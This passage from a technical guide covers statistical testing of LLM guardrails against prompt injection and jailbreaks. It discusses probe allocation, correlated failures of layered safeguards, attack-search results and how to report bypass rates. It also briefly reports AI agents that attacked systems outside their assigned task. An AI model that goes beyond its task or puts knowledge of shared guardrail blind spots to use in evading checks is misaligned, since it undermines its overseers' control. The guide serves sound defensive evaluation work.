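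The theory behind the rule is also less settled for small tests. Szechtman and Yücesan (2008), in *A New Perspective on Feasibility Determination*, derive allocations that are optimal as the number of samples approaches infinity. *Dynamic Sampling Allocation Under Finite Simulation Budget for Feasibility Determination* finds that the best allocation for a finite budget can differ significantly from these. With a few hundred probes, the tester can use the formula as a guide to which nodes need more testing, but should check the resulting probe counts with a power calculation like the one above.

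### Allocating to find bypasses

Developers who want examples of bypasses to fix need yet another allocation. *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of choosing test inputs for DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. On average, 200 tests chosen at random from 3,000 reviews found about 20 errors. Grouping the reviews by the model's confidence and sampling from each group found about 79.

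Although this stratified method was among the best at finding errors, it gave the least accurate estimates of the overall error rate. Simple random sampling was among the most accurate. Correctly weighted stratified sampling shouldn't perform so badly, so the result may reflect how the study formed or weighted the groups. The raw share of failures in a stratified sample like this isn't a bypass rate. In this example, it is almost four times the share in the random sample.

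### A pilot followed by the rest

The Neyman formula requires the bypass rates that the test is supposed to measure. One solution is to run a pilot at every node and use the results to divide the remaining probes. *Position* (2025), a paper about the theory behind AI evaluations, describes this two-step procedure for testing a language model with a fixed number of queries.

As with a single guardrail, a pilot that finds no bypasses is misleading if the tester uses the observed rate directly, because the estimated standard deviation is then zero. If this happens at node C, the most important node, the formula gives it no further probes.

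Economists have studied the same problem in experiments that compare a treatment with a control group. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (Cai and Rafi, 2022) shows that with a small pilot, Neyman allocation can give less precise results than an equal split when the groups are about equally variable or extreme outcomes are common. In simulations based on real experiments, *When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) found that a pilot of 30 observations could raise the variance by as much as 72% on average in a design with several strata, compared with at most 5.6% for the standard balanced design. In six of nine cases, the average loss was infinite because some pilots led to a group with no observations.

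Yamin proposes the more cautious rule of computing a confidence interval for each group's standard deviation and using its midpoint in the Neyman formula. The table applies this idea to the three nodes, using 95% Wilson intervals for the rates. Both allocations include the 40 pilot probes.

| Node | Bypasses in 40 pilot probes | Total probes using observed rates | Total probes using interval midpoints |
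|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 279 | 124 |
| B | 6 | 681 | 338 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 538 |

If the true rates are 20%, 15% and 5%, allocating probes by the observed rates gives more than ten times the minimum variance, while the cautious allocation gives 4% more than the minimum.

Another remedy is to combine information from all the pilots. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on benchmark tasks that six language models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The method uses the pilot results from all tasks to estimate how much success rates vary from task to task, so a task with no successes in the pilot still gets an estimated variance above zero. Compared with an equal split, the method reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% with 8 runs per task and 33.6% with 64. A rule that used the observed rates directly reduced the variance by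 at most 8.5%, even though the researchers chose its pilot size with hindsight. Perfect knowledge of the success rates would have reduced it by about 60%.

Those tests had between 19 and 100 tasks each. A system with five nodes has much less information to share, and its guardrails may be too different for the results from one to be much use in judging another. The interval midpoints are the simpler choice for such a system.

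The pilot also matters less when the weights differ greatly. The standard deviation of a single probe is 0.22 at a bypass rate of 5% and 0.50 at 50%, a ratio of 2.3, while the weights in the example differ by a factor of 12. Dividing the 1,000 probes in proportion to the weights alone gives 62, 188 and 750 probes, with a variance only 7% above the minimum. A tester with reasonable weights can therefore start from that split and change it only if the pilot gives clear evidence for doing so. Bypass rates far below 1% would make a larger difference because their standard deviations are much smaller.

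Yamin suggests a pilot of about *n*^(2/3) from a total budget of *n*, or 100 of 1,000. This rule is for experiments with two groups, so it is only a rough guide here. It would mean about 33 pilot probes at each of the three nodes, close to Schneider's minimum for a low-impact node.

Adding the counts from the pilot and the later stage makes the estimated bypass rates slightly too low on average. A node with unusually few bypasses in the pilot gets fewer probes afterwards, so its low estimate is less likely to be corrected, while a node with unusually many gets more probes, which pull its estimate back towards the true rate. Shen and colleagues avoid this bias by fixing the weight of each stage before the pilot, for example 10% for the pilot rate and 90% for the later rate.

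### Minimums, maximums and uncertain budgets

The formula can give a low-weight node so few probes that the result is useless by itself. A fourth node with a weight of 0.1 and an expected rate of 20% would get about ten. Raising that to 40 increases the variance of the total harm by only about 2%, so a minimum adds little variance when only a few nodes need it. Wright notes that estimating a group's variance takes at least two observations, but for a guardrail that rarely fails, two probes would almost always give the same result. Schneider's 30 to 50 is a more useful minimum, though it comes from practice, not a formula.

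A node may also need a maximum number of probes. If the tester has only 400 distinct payloads for node C and the guardrail always gives the same verdict on the same text, the other 240 probes would add no information. The tester should run them on the other nodes or use that part of the budget to get new payloads. Wright gives a method that finds the best whole-number allocation with a minimum and a maximum for each group.

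Sometimes the tester doesn't know how many probes the budget will cover, for instance because people have to score the results and may work more slowly than planned. Kadane faced this problem when planning an audit of a government database. His solution starts with one observation in each group and then always adds the next one where it reduces the variance most per dollar. In the notation used here, raising a node's total from *j* − 1 to *j* probes gives a reduction per dollar of

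*w*²*p*(1 − *p*) / [*c* · *j*(*j* − 1)]

With equal costs, the fourth and fifth probes in the example both go to node C, the sixth goes to node B, and node A doesn't get its second probe until the fifteenth. Whenever the money runs out, the probes sent so far are the best allocation for what they cost, given the assumed weights and rates. This guarantee doesn't apply if testing stops because of the results.

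## Combining the rates of several guardrails on one attack path

To weight a node by harm, the tester needs to know the share of attacks that get past the later controls. Multiplying those controls' separately measured bypass rates gives this share only if the controls fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the case for layered defence to this calculation. Schneider warns that the same kind of payload can defeat several controls on a path, so multiplying their rates makes the path look safer than it is.

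### The joint bypass rate of two guardrails

Suppose two guardrails with bypass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ check the same payload, and an attack succeeds only if it gets past both. Score each guardrail 1 if it lets the payload through and 0 if it blocks it. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both fail, so the average of that product is the joint bypass rate. The correlation *ρ* is this average minus *p*₁*p*₂, divided by the standard deviations of the two scores. Rearranging gives

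joint bypass rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Multiplying the rates is the special case *ρ* = 0. The table shows how the result changes when both rates are 15%.

| Correlation | Joint bypass rate | Share of the first guardrail's bypasses that also pass the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 4.8% | 32% |
| 0.6 | 9.9% | 66% |
| 1 | 15% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.6, more than four times as many attacks succeed as multiplying the miss rates would predict. The second guardrail still blocks about a third of the attacks that the first one misses, but it would block 85% of them if the two were independent.

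The correlation can reach 1 only if the two rates are equal. For rates of 5% and 15%, the highest possible value is about 0.55, and at that value every payload that gets past the better guardrail also gets past the weaker one. A moderate-looking correlation can therefore mean that the weaker guardrail adds nothing.

Testing guardrails separately doesn't measure the correlation between them. Two separate rates of 15% are compatible with any joint rate from 0% to 15%. Until someone has tested the guardrails together, it is cautious to assume that the joint rate equals the lower of the two separate rates.

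### Why guardrails fail together

Guardrails can fail together because some payloads are harder to block than others. In the earlier example, 70% of attacks were in the body of an email and 30% were in attachments. The guardrail missed 5% of the first type and 40% of the second, or 15.5% overall. Suppose a second guardrail has the same rates and the two fail independently within each type of attack. Both then miss 0.7 × 0.25% + 0.3 × 16% = 5.0% of attacks, about twice the 2.4% given by multiplying the overall rates. An attacker who sends only attachments gets past both guardrails 16% of the time.

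Real detectors show a similar pattern. *Send a SCOUT First* (2026) compared several prompt-injection detectors on the same samples and found that their errors were concentrated in certain kinds of input but were not identical.

LLM judges appear especially prone to shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine judges on a text classification task. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. By the design effect formula, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges.

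*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) compared combinations of controls that approve or block an AI agent's next action. One control was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of the action, and the others were LLM judges. The test included 560 actions that a control should block.

| Combination | Missed by each alone | Predicted joint misses | Observed joint misses | 95% Wilson interval |
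|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 3.6% to 7.3% |
| Rules and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 0.6% to 2.6% |

The two judges in the table came from the same company, but Yang found no clear advantage in combining judges from different companies. Combining different mechanisms worked better. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's jailbreak defences in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A detector that reads the model's internal activations seemed to pick up different signals than a separate classifier did, and the two together could be more robust than either alone.

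Seven joint misses are too few to prove that rules and judges fail independently, and Yang does not claim to have proved it. On another team's collection of risky code, every control missed most cases, and the rules and judges tended to fail together. No attacker adapted to the controls in either test.

Lowering one guardrail's own miss rate doesn't necessarily lower the combined miss rate either. Extra rules for cloud systems lowered the rule set's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%, but they caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

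### A test of seven safeguards

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around two open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B. The strongest was a guard model with 8 billion parameters. The others were two detectors that read the protected model's activations, a filter for improbable text, a filter for unusual tokens, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that answers several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote. For each safeguard, a separate automated search optimised prompts for 100 harmful requests. The researchers repeated this three times with different random seeds, and an LLM judged whether each answer was harmful.

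They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviours | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests succeed |
| Joint failure on the same input | Send identical prompts to both safeguards |
| Success against the assembled stack | Attack the whole system with every safeguard in place |

The identity for the joint bypass rate holds only when both guardrails receive the same inputs. If each is tested with prompts optimised against it, the same request may get past both, even though each would have blocked the prompt that got past the other.

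For shared vulnerable behaviours on Vicuna, the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model had correlations from 0.49 to 0.65. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the search repeatedly against Vicuna with no safeguard, and pairs of these runs had an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.03, a difference too small for the test to detect because the typical 95% interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. The correlations are therefore not strong evidence that the safeguards share a weakness. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded without safeguards removed 71% of the average correlation, so most of it came from the requests and the model and would have appeared whichever safeguards were compared.

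Every safeguard received the same set of 800 of the optimised prompts. Four of the seven blocked at most 30 prompts and otherwise left Vicuna's answer unchanged. Two of those blocked none, so their correlation was exactly 1 even though they work in different ways. Without the results for the unprotected model, a tester could mistake this correlation for a shared blind spot, when neither filter had any effect. This test used only one of the three repetitions.

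The table compares the assembled stack's attack success rate with two estimates from the separate tests of each safeguard. The first estimate multiplies the attack success rates from those tests. The second, which Alotaibi and Ahmed call the intersection, counts the requests that succeeded against every safeguard when each was attacked separately.

| Stack on Vicuna | Rates multiplied | Intersection | Assembled stack | Best single safeguard |
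|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six, without the guard model | 14% | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 0.4% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

Multiplying the success rates gives a badly wrong result here because each rate includes Vicuna's own refusals. With no safeguard, 74% of attacks succeeded, so a filter that blocks nothing would also have a rate of about 74%. Multiplying by that rate would credit the filter with stopping another quarter of attacks.

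The intersection is closer, but still 10 percentage points too low for the six safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the search could explain much of it. Two runs against unprotected Vicuna, with a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, have an intersection of about 67%. That is 7 points below the success rate, even though there are no safeguards to interact. The four assembled pairs they tested had gaps of 7 to 9 points.

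None of those pairs let through fewer attacks than its stronger member alone. All six safeguards together did somewhat better than the best one alone, so the extra safeguards had some value despite the correlation. The assembled stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, whereas only 60 were refused by at least one of the seven safeguards when each was tested alone.

The results depend on the attack and the model. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the first search and 19% from a second method that used an LLM to rewrite prompts, although the second method made a thirtieth as many attempts. On Llama 2, only about 15% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, and the control correlations varied too much for a useful comparison, from 0.17 to 0.50. For the six weaker safeguards, the intersection was again too low, at 1.3% compared with 6.3% for the assembled stack.

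Both models are small and old, and the study covers single-message jailbreaks, not prompt injections, so its percentages are poor estimates for a current system. The comparison with an unprotected model would be useful in any test of this kind.

### How many probes reach the second guardrail

The joint bypass rate can also be calculated as the first guardrail's bypass rate multiplied by the second's rate *on payloads that got past the first*. This calculation needs no assumption about correlation, but it takes far more probes. If 15% of 300 payloads get past the first guardrail, only 45 are left to test the second.

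With 45 probes and a bypass rate of 15%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Reducing it to the usual 5 points takes 196 probes. Since only about 15% of payloads get through, the tester needs to start with about 1,300 (196/0.15). The number that get through varies by chance, and starting with about 1,450 gives a 95% chance that at least 196 will.

Even this may be too few, because the second guardrail's rate on these payloads may be much higher than its overall rate. At a correlation of 0.6, its rate on these payloads is 66%. Estimating that rate with a 5-point margin requires 345 payloads that get past the first guardrail, so the test has to start with 2,300.

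Repeating the same 45 payloads doesn't make up the shortfall. Resubmitting blocked payloads to the first guardrail until they get through isn't a good solution either, because it would give too much weight to payloads that rarely pass.

*Confidently Wrong* gives an example of measuring a second barrier this way. The first barrier was a prompt-injection detector, and the second was the model's own tendency to ignore injected instructions. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, missed 68% of 210 injections. Of those it missed, 38% worked on a small Qwen model, compared with 46% of those it caught. The intervals for these two rates overlap, so there is no sign that the detector let through mainly weak attacks or mainly strong ones. Overall, 26% of the injections got past both barriers. Multiplying the separate rates gives 28%, which is close, but the tester couldn't have known that without checking the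 same injections at both barriers.

### Sending the same payloads to both guardrails

If the tester only needs the joint bypass rate, 300 payloads may be enough. Suppose the tester sends every payload directly to each of the two guardrails. Each guardrail lets through 45, and 30 payloads get through both. The joint rate is 30/300, or 10%, with a Wilson interval of 7.1% to 13.9%. The correlation between the two guardrails' results is (0.10 − 0.0225)/0.1275, or about 0.6.

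Testing each guardrail on its own set of 300 payloads would give the same two rates of 15%, but multiplying them gives a combined rate of 2.25%. The 95% interval, which accounts for the sampling error of both rates, is about 1.5% to 3.3%. This interval looks more precise than the result of the joint test, but it excludes the true rate.

The tester can send the second guardrail only the 45 payloads that got past the first, which takes 345 checks instead of 600 and gives the same estimate of the joint rate. Running all 600 also lets the tester estimate the second guardrail's overall rate and the correlation between the two guardrails, which the organisation may need if it plans to replace the first.

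A direct-access test of this kind is accurate only if each guardrail receives the text it would receive in the real system. If the first guardrail rewrites or shortens its input, the second has to be tested on the altered version. An LLM judge that scores both guardrails can also create a false correlation by making the same mistake about each of them on one payload, so the tester should calibrate the judge on these cases too.

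### How uncertainty carries into the path rate

For a longer path, the path rate is the product of the rates at each node, where each rate applies to attacks that got past the earlier nodes. The relative margins, *d*/*p*, combine approximately as

(*d*/*p*)² for the path = sum of (*d*/*p*)² for the nodes

Suppose the goal-lock classifier in the email assistant lets through 15% of 300 payloads. The tester turns 40 of the successful ones into outgoing emails, and a reviewer approves 20 of them. The margin is 4.0 percentage points for the classifier's 15% rate, or 27% of that rate, and 15.5 points for the reviewer's 50% rate, or 31% of that rate. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined rate of 7.5%, with a relative margin of √(0.27² + 0.31²) = 41%, or about 3.1 percentage points.

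Even unlimited probes of the classifier would reduce that margin only to about 2.3 points. The remaining 2.3 points come from the small number of emails the reviewer saw, so testing the reviewer on more emails would help. With a fixed budget, the allocation formula for separate nodes doesn't apply directly, because probes at the first node also determine how many reach the second.

The formula for relative margins is inaccurate when a node has only a few bypasses, and it fails when there are none. A simulation can handle both cases by repeatedly drawing each rate from its beta distribution and multiplying the draws together. The middle 95% of the products is the 95% interval for the path.

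When the same random sample of payloads is run through the whole path, it is simpler to count the payloads that get past every guardrail. Suppose 45 of 300 payloads get past the first guardrail and the second blocks them all. The 95% upper bound on the second guardrail's bypass rate for such payloads is a weak 6.4%, because only 45 payloads reached it. But none of the 300 got past both guardrails, so the 95% upper bound on the joint bypass rate is 1.0%.

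### Testing the whole path

Direct-access tests don't show whether an attack can reach a node, how the controls work together, or whether timing and stored memory change the result. Schneider therefore also wants the most dangerous paths tested from start to finish. For the email assistant, the tester would send real emails to a copy of the system and count how many cause a confidential attachment to leave it.

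A whole-path test measures the rate the organisation cares about, so the tester doesn't have to estimate a correlation. But each attempt takes more effort, and a blocked email gives no information about the controls it never reached. Sending the same payloads to individual controls shows more clearly where the path is weak. In a test copy, the tester can sometimes get both kinds of information by repeating the attempt with the controls set to record their decisions without enforcing them.

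Schneider doesn't say what share of the budget to use for whole-path tests, but the limit for the path gives a starting point. For his example limit of 5%, a test takes 59 attempts if it allows no bypass and 93 if it allows one. If each attempt uses as much of the budget as one direct probe, it is reasonable to reserve about 10% of a 1,000-probe budget for each of the one or two highest-impact paths. With only 300 probes, 93 attempts on one path would take almost a third of the budget. If each attempt uses as much as five direct probes, even the 59-attempt test would take about 30% of a 1,000-probe budget. A stricter limit also raises the share, since a 1% limit takes at least 299 attempts.

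These attempts also check the estimate from the node tests. If the tester predicts a path rate of 10% and then sees no successes in 59 attempts, the prediction is almost certainly wrong for these emails, because a true rate of 10% would produce no successes only about 0.2% of the time. An earlier control may be blocking attacks that the tester assumed would reach the guardrails. If more attacks succeed than predicted, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference, the controls may be interfering with one another. In that case, the organisation should use the whole-path result for its decision.

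## Reporting a bypass rate with its uncertainty

A bypass rate reported without an interval looks more precise than it is. Schneider warns that presenting the rate to managers this way gives them "a false sense of precision". The rate also looks too precise if the report gives an interval that covers only random sampling error and doesn't mention larger errors. Readers are less likely to notice this problem because an interval looks careful.

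Two companies' results for the same model show how large the errors not covered by a sampling interval can be. Both companies used a benchmark of hidden instructions from the security firm Gray Swan and counted how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic reported 20.0%, as quoted in the Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 27.0%, from a test of 1,810 attacks. If each rate came from that many independent trials, its margin of error would be about 2 percentage points, and neither interval would include the other company's result. The attacks, the settings or the version of the model probably differed, and a sampling interval doesn't account for any of these differences.

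### Rewriting "85% effective"

Suppose a security team reports that "the goal-lock classifier is 85% effective". This could mean that the classifier blocks 85% of attacks. It could also mean that the classifier is 85% accurate. On a test that is half attacks and half harmless requests, a classifier that allows every harmless request and blocks only 70% of attacks has that accuracy. Or the team could mean that the classifier reduces successful attacks by 85%, for example from 20% of attempts without it to 3% with it.

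The table gives a fuller report of the same result, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | 45 of 300 probes got through, or 15% |
| Interval | 11% to 20% (95%, Wilson method) |
| Payloads | 300 different texts, each sent once, drawn at random from a list of 2,000 instructions for hijacking an email summary |
| Scoring | A program read the classifier's "allow" or "block"; two people had confirmed that every payload was an attack |
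| Harmless requests blocked | 6 of 300, or 2% (95% interval 1% to 4%) |
| Guardrail | Classifier version 2.3, with its model version, threshold, temperature and prompt template |
| Date | 14 to 16 September 2026 |
| Access | Direct calls to the classifier; the tester saw only its decisions and did not adapt the payloads |
| Not covered | New kinds of attack, repeated attempts, and whether an email can reach the classifier |
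| Decision | Keep the classifier, because the upper end of the interval, 19.5%, is below the 20% limit set before the test |

The most useful entries are the two counts, because readers can use them to compute an interval with any method and confidence level. The number of different payloads matters almost as much. If the tester had sent 30 payloads ten times each, with a within-payload correlation of 0.5, the same 45 bypasses would give an interval of about 8% to 27%, which would no longer justify the decision to keep the classifier.

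In this example, scoring adds almost no error because a program reads the classifier's decision. If an LLM judge had scored the probes, the report would also need the uncorrected count, the results of the hand check, and a corrected rate whose interval includes the uncertainty in both the count and the hand check. If two reasonable oracles give different rates, the tester should report both rates.

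The number of decimal places should match the margin of error. With a margin of 4 points, "15.0%" is no more informative than "15%". The tester should still compare the unrounded interval with the limit, because 19.5% rounds up to 20%.

A short version for an email might read: "In September 2026, version 2.3 of the goal-lock classifier let through 45 of 300 different hijacking instructions (15%, 95% interval 11% to 20%). We tested it by itself, with one attempt per instruction."

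### What system cards report

AI companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, which describes the model and their tests of it. Most of these tests measure how well the model itself resists attacks, often without the separate guardrails that protect customers.

The card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published in September 2026, gives 95% intervals for a test on a fixed set of jailbreaks but none in its text on prompt injection. OpenAI writes that the model's average rate of resisting hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in internal tests, but does not say how many attacks the tests used. Measuring a 0.21% failure rate reliably to the second decimal place would take about 3.2 million independent probes.

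OpenAI describes the Gray Swan test more completely, giving the number of attacks (1,810), the number of attempts per scenario (15) and the estimated success rate (8.5% for Astra). But this rate is an average across behaviours, the harmful actions that the attackers wanted, so an interval for new behaviours would depend on how many behaviours the test included. 1,810 attacks on a few dozen behaviours would give much less information than 1,810 independent trials.

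Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, says in its summary that the model did "similarly or better" than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), shortens this to "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The card's summary also describes an election-integrity score as slightly lower than before but within the margin of error. That is a better way to report a small difference because it tells the reader that chance could explain it.

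Percentages reported without a sample size can also come from a very small test. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic tested as an agent that operates a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The smallest test that could produce both percentages has 14 scenarios, with 11 successes without safeguards and 8 with them. The Wilson intervals would then be 52% to 92% and 33% to 79%. The real test may have had many more scenarios, but a reader can't tell from the percentages alone.

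Reporting the number of successes and the number of runs lets readers calculate the uncertainty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 used known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine to execute its own code in four of 410 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate is 0.4% to 2.5%. It would be wider if many runs targeted the same flaw.

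### Reporting zero

A bypass rate of 0% especially needs an interval, because readers may take it as proof that the attack cannot work. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5. If each scenario counts as one trial, the 95% upper bound on the bypass rate is 2.3%. This good result is still compatible with a bypass in one of every 50 similar scenarios, and it does not cover attackers with better methods.

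OpenAI reported the same 0% result differently in its launch post and system card for Astra. The result comes from a test that OpenAI built after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test measures whether a model given a very hard hacking task will attack systems outside the task. In the launch post, OpenAI writes that Astra did so in "0% of cases", compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI adds that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority, because the test used only two planted targets and unusually difficult tasks.

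The card gives Sol's rate as 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. If the launch post describes the same test, the figures may differ because the reasoning settings differed. Readers could tell if both documents gave the setting and the number of runs.

### What test tools report

Open-source tools can send hundreds of probes automatically, but the tester may have to do the statistics. A Karakun article criticises Garak and promptfoo for judging each response as a single pass or fail, without a statistical test over several trials. A developer of Tiberius, a competing tool, wrote the article, so testers should check the number of repeats and the statistics in the version they use.

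A tester can calculate an interval from any tool's results if the tool exports the individual probes. The totals alone may be misleading because some probes can be related. PyRIT, a toolkit from Microsoft, can convert one payload into many encodings, languages and formats. Schneider recommends it for generating hundreds of variations, but the tester needs to record which original payload each came from. Some of Garak's probes adapt to earlier responses, so the tester should count each series of adaptive attempts as one trial.

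DeepTeam, another open-source tool, covers more than 50 types of vulnerability and more than 20 attack methods. Sending one probe for each combination would produce at least 1,000 pass-or-fail results. That could be enough to estimate the overall bypass rate, but one probe gives almost no information about any single combination. Even if every combination had the same 1% bypass rate, about ten in every 1,000 probes would bypass the guardrail.

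*Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an academic comparison of eight guardrails, shows that fuller reporting is practical. The researchers used 100 cases per condition and gave bootstrap intervals. They fixed the version of each system, sent every system the same cases, and compared the effect of each attack with how often a system's answer changed when nothing else did. In a smaller test, an automated search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against one guardrail and 11 of 50 against another, a gap that Li and colleagues say could be due to chance. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the difference of 12 percentage points has a 95% interval of about −2 to 26.

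### Choosing one rate from many

A system card may contain dozens of rates that can support very different conclusions. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while in the graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. These figures are all accurate, so a headline could call the same model perfectly safe or usually unsafe, depending on which it used. For Opus 4.8, a later VentureBeat headline used the rate of about 31% for a browser agent before safeguards engaged. In coding, the success rate was 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

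These rates differ because the conditions differ, so the report should give the one that matches the planned use and show the others beside it. Rates can also differ by chance alone. If a tester sends a guardrail 100 payloads from each of 20 attack families, and the true bypass rate is 15% for every family, the highest observed rate will average about 22% and the lowest about 9%. A vendor or critic could mislead readers by publishing only the rate that suits them.

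If a tester reports independent 95% intervals for 20 payload families, there is a 64% chance that at least one interval misses the true rate. Raising the confidence level of each interval to 99.75% keeps the chance of any miss to about 5%, but it widens the interval for 22 bypasses in 100 probes from 15%–31% to 12%–37%. If the tester wants to report only the worst family, it is better to send new payloads from that family and report the new rate.

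The choice of payloads can introduce the same bias. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreaks by having attacking models write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI explains that it therefore expects those models to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. This helps test whether Astra had learned to resist only familiar attacks, but the comparison with older models is still unfair.

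Guardrail teams often create this problem by saving every successful payload and testing the next version on the collection. Suppose a guardrail has an average bypass rate of 15% and a within-payload correlation *r* of 0.5. The tester sends many payloads once and keeps those that get through. If the tester sends them again to the *same* guardrail, the expected bypass rate is

*p* + *r*(1 − *p*) = 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 57.5%

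The guardrail now appears to block 42.5% of the payloads that previously got past it, although nothing has changed. The saved payloads are still useful for checking that an old weakness has not returned. To measure whether the guardrail has improved, the tester needs to send a fresh sample of payloads to both versions.

### Ranking on small differences

On Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 5.9% for Sonnet 5. Schneier on Security quotes a passage that calls Opus 5 the most robust model evaluated. Even with 1,810 independent trials per model, the 0.6-point difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 would have a margin of error of about 1 point. Sonnet 5 would be clearly worse than both, but the order of the other two would be uncertain unless a paired analysis gave a narrower interval.

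In OpenAI's tests of whether Astra causes harm while using workplace software, the overall rate of harmful outcomes was 3.4% without a policy that tells the model when to ask for approval, and 3.0% with it. OpenAI writes that the policy reduced the rate, but a test with separate samples would need about 30,000 tasks per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small. The same policy appeared to help GPT-5.6 Sol much more, lowering the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%.

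If the interval for the difference between two guardrails' bypass rates includes zero, a tester can report them as tied and choose between them on cost, speed or the number of harmless requests they block. Listing tied guardrails alphabetically prevents readers from treating the order as a ranking.

### How long a result stays valid

A bypass rate describes one version of a system, so it has no fixed expiry date. Schneider advises retesting high-impact nodes after major changes such as a model update, a new tool connection or an edited prompt template. The same reasoning applies to a new threshold or a new version of the LLM that scores the probes.

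Some changes affect only part of the system. If the email assistant gains a tool for posting to a public calendar, the old rate may still describe how well the goal-lock classifier handles attempts to forward an attachment, but it doesn't cover attempts to post the attachment to the calendar. The tester has to add this new path to the attack tree and write payloads for it.

The test can also change. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health benchmark after finding an error in the test configuration, and updated some of its alignment tests. It also retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models score too close to 100% for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones because the data, graders and policies have changed. A guardrail report should therefore give the versions of both the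 test and the guardrail, and keep a dated list of corrections.

A bypass rate can become outdated even when the system's operator changes nothing. Schneider cites Anthropic's warning that controls which work mainly by slowing attackers may become much weaker against attackers who use AI. Providers may also replace a hosted model without notice. A small regular test can catch large changes in the rate.

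For example, a team could send the goal-lock classifier 100 fresh payloads every month and investigate whenever 23 or more get through. If the true bypass rate stayed at 15%, chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 2% of months, or at least once in about 24% of years. If the rate doubled to 30%, the monthly test would trigger one 95% of the time. It would catch a rise to 20% only about a quarter of the time, so it can't replace a full test after a known change.

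### Labelling the evidence

An attack tree usually contains some untested controls. Schneider gives each node one of five labels to show which parts of the tree are based on evidence.

| Label | Evidence | Example for the goal-lock classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | No test | The team has listed the classifier as a control |
| Design-reviewed | Analysis of the architecture only | An engineer has confirmed that every plan passes through it |
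| Lab-validated | The control passed a test under controlled conditions | A direct-access test found 45 bypasses in 300 probes, with a limit of 20% |
| End-to-end validated | A test of the whole path confirmed the result | The team has sent test emails to a copy of the assistant |
| Regression-tested | The control held in several versions of the system | The team has repeated the test after each update |

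The labels show the kind of test but not its size. A classifier that blocked three probes and one that blocked 300 could both be labelled "lab-validated". The order of the labels can also mislead, because a team can repeat a direct-access test on ten versions without ever testing the whole path. Each label therefore needs the date, version, counts and limit beside it. After a major change, the team should mark the label as out of date until it has repeated the test.

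### A pass or fail label for non-specialists

Managers and customers often want a simple pass or fail label, which has advantages. The organisation has to approve or reject the guardrail, and a label matches that decision directly. A manager who sees "15%, interval 11% to 20%" may not know whether that is good, or may focus on whichever end supports an existing opinion. If the organisation fixed the limit before the test, a label also leaves less room for argument afterwards.

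A reader may take "pass" to mean that the guardrail is secure, when it means only that the bypass rate is below the limit for one set of payloads. A pass/fail label also doesn't show how close the result was. If the limit is 20% and the upper ends of two guardrails' intervals are 19.5% and 20.5%, one passes and the other fails, even though the test can hardly distinguish them.

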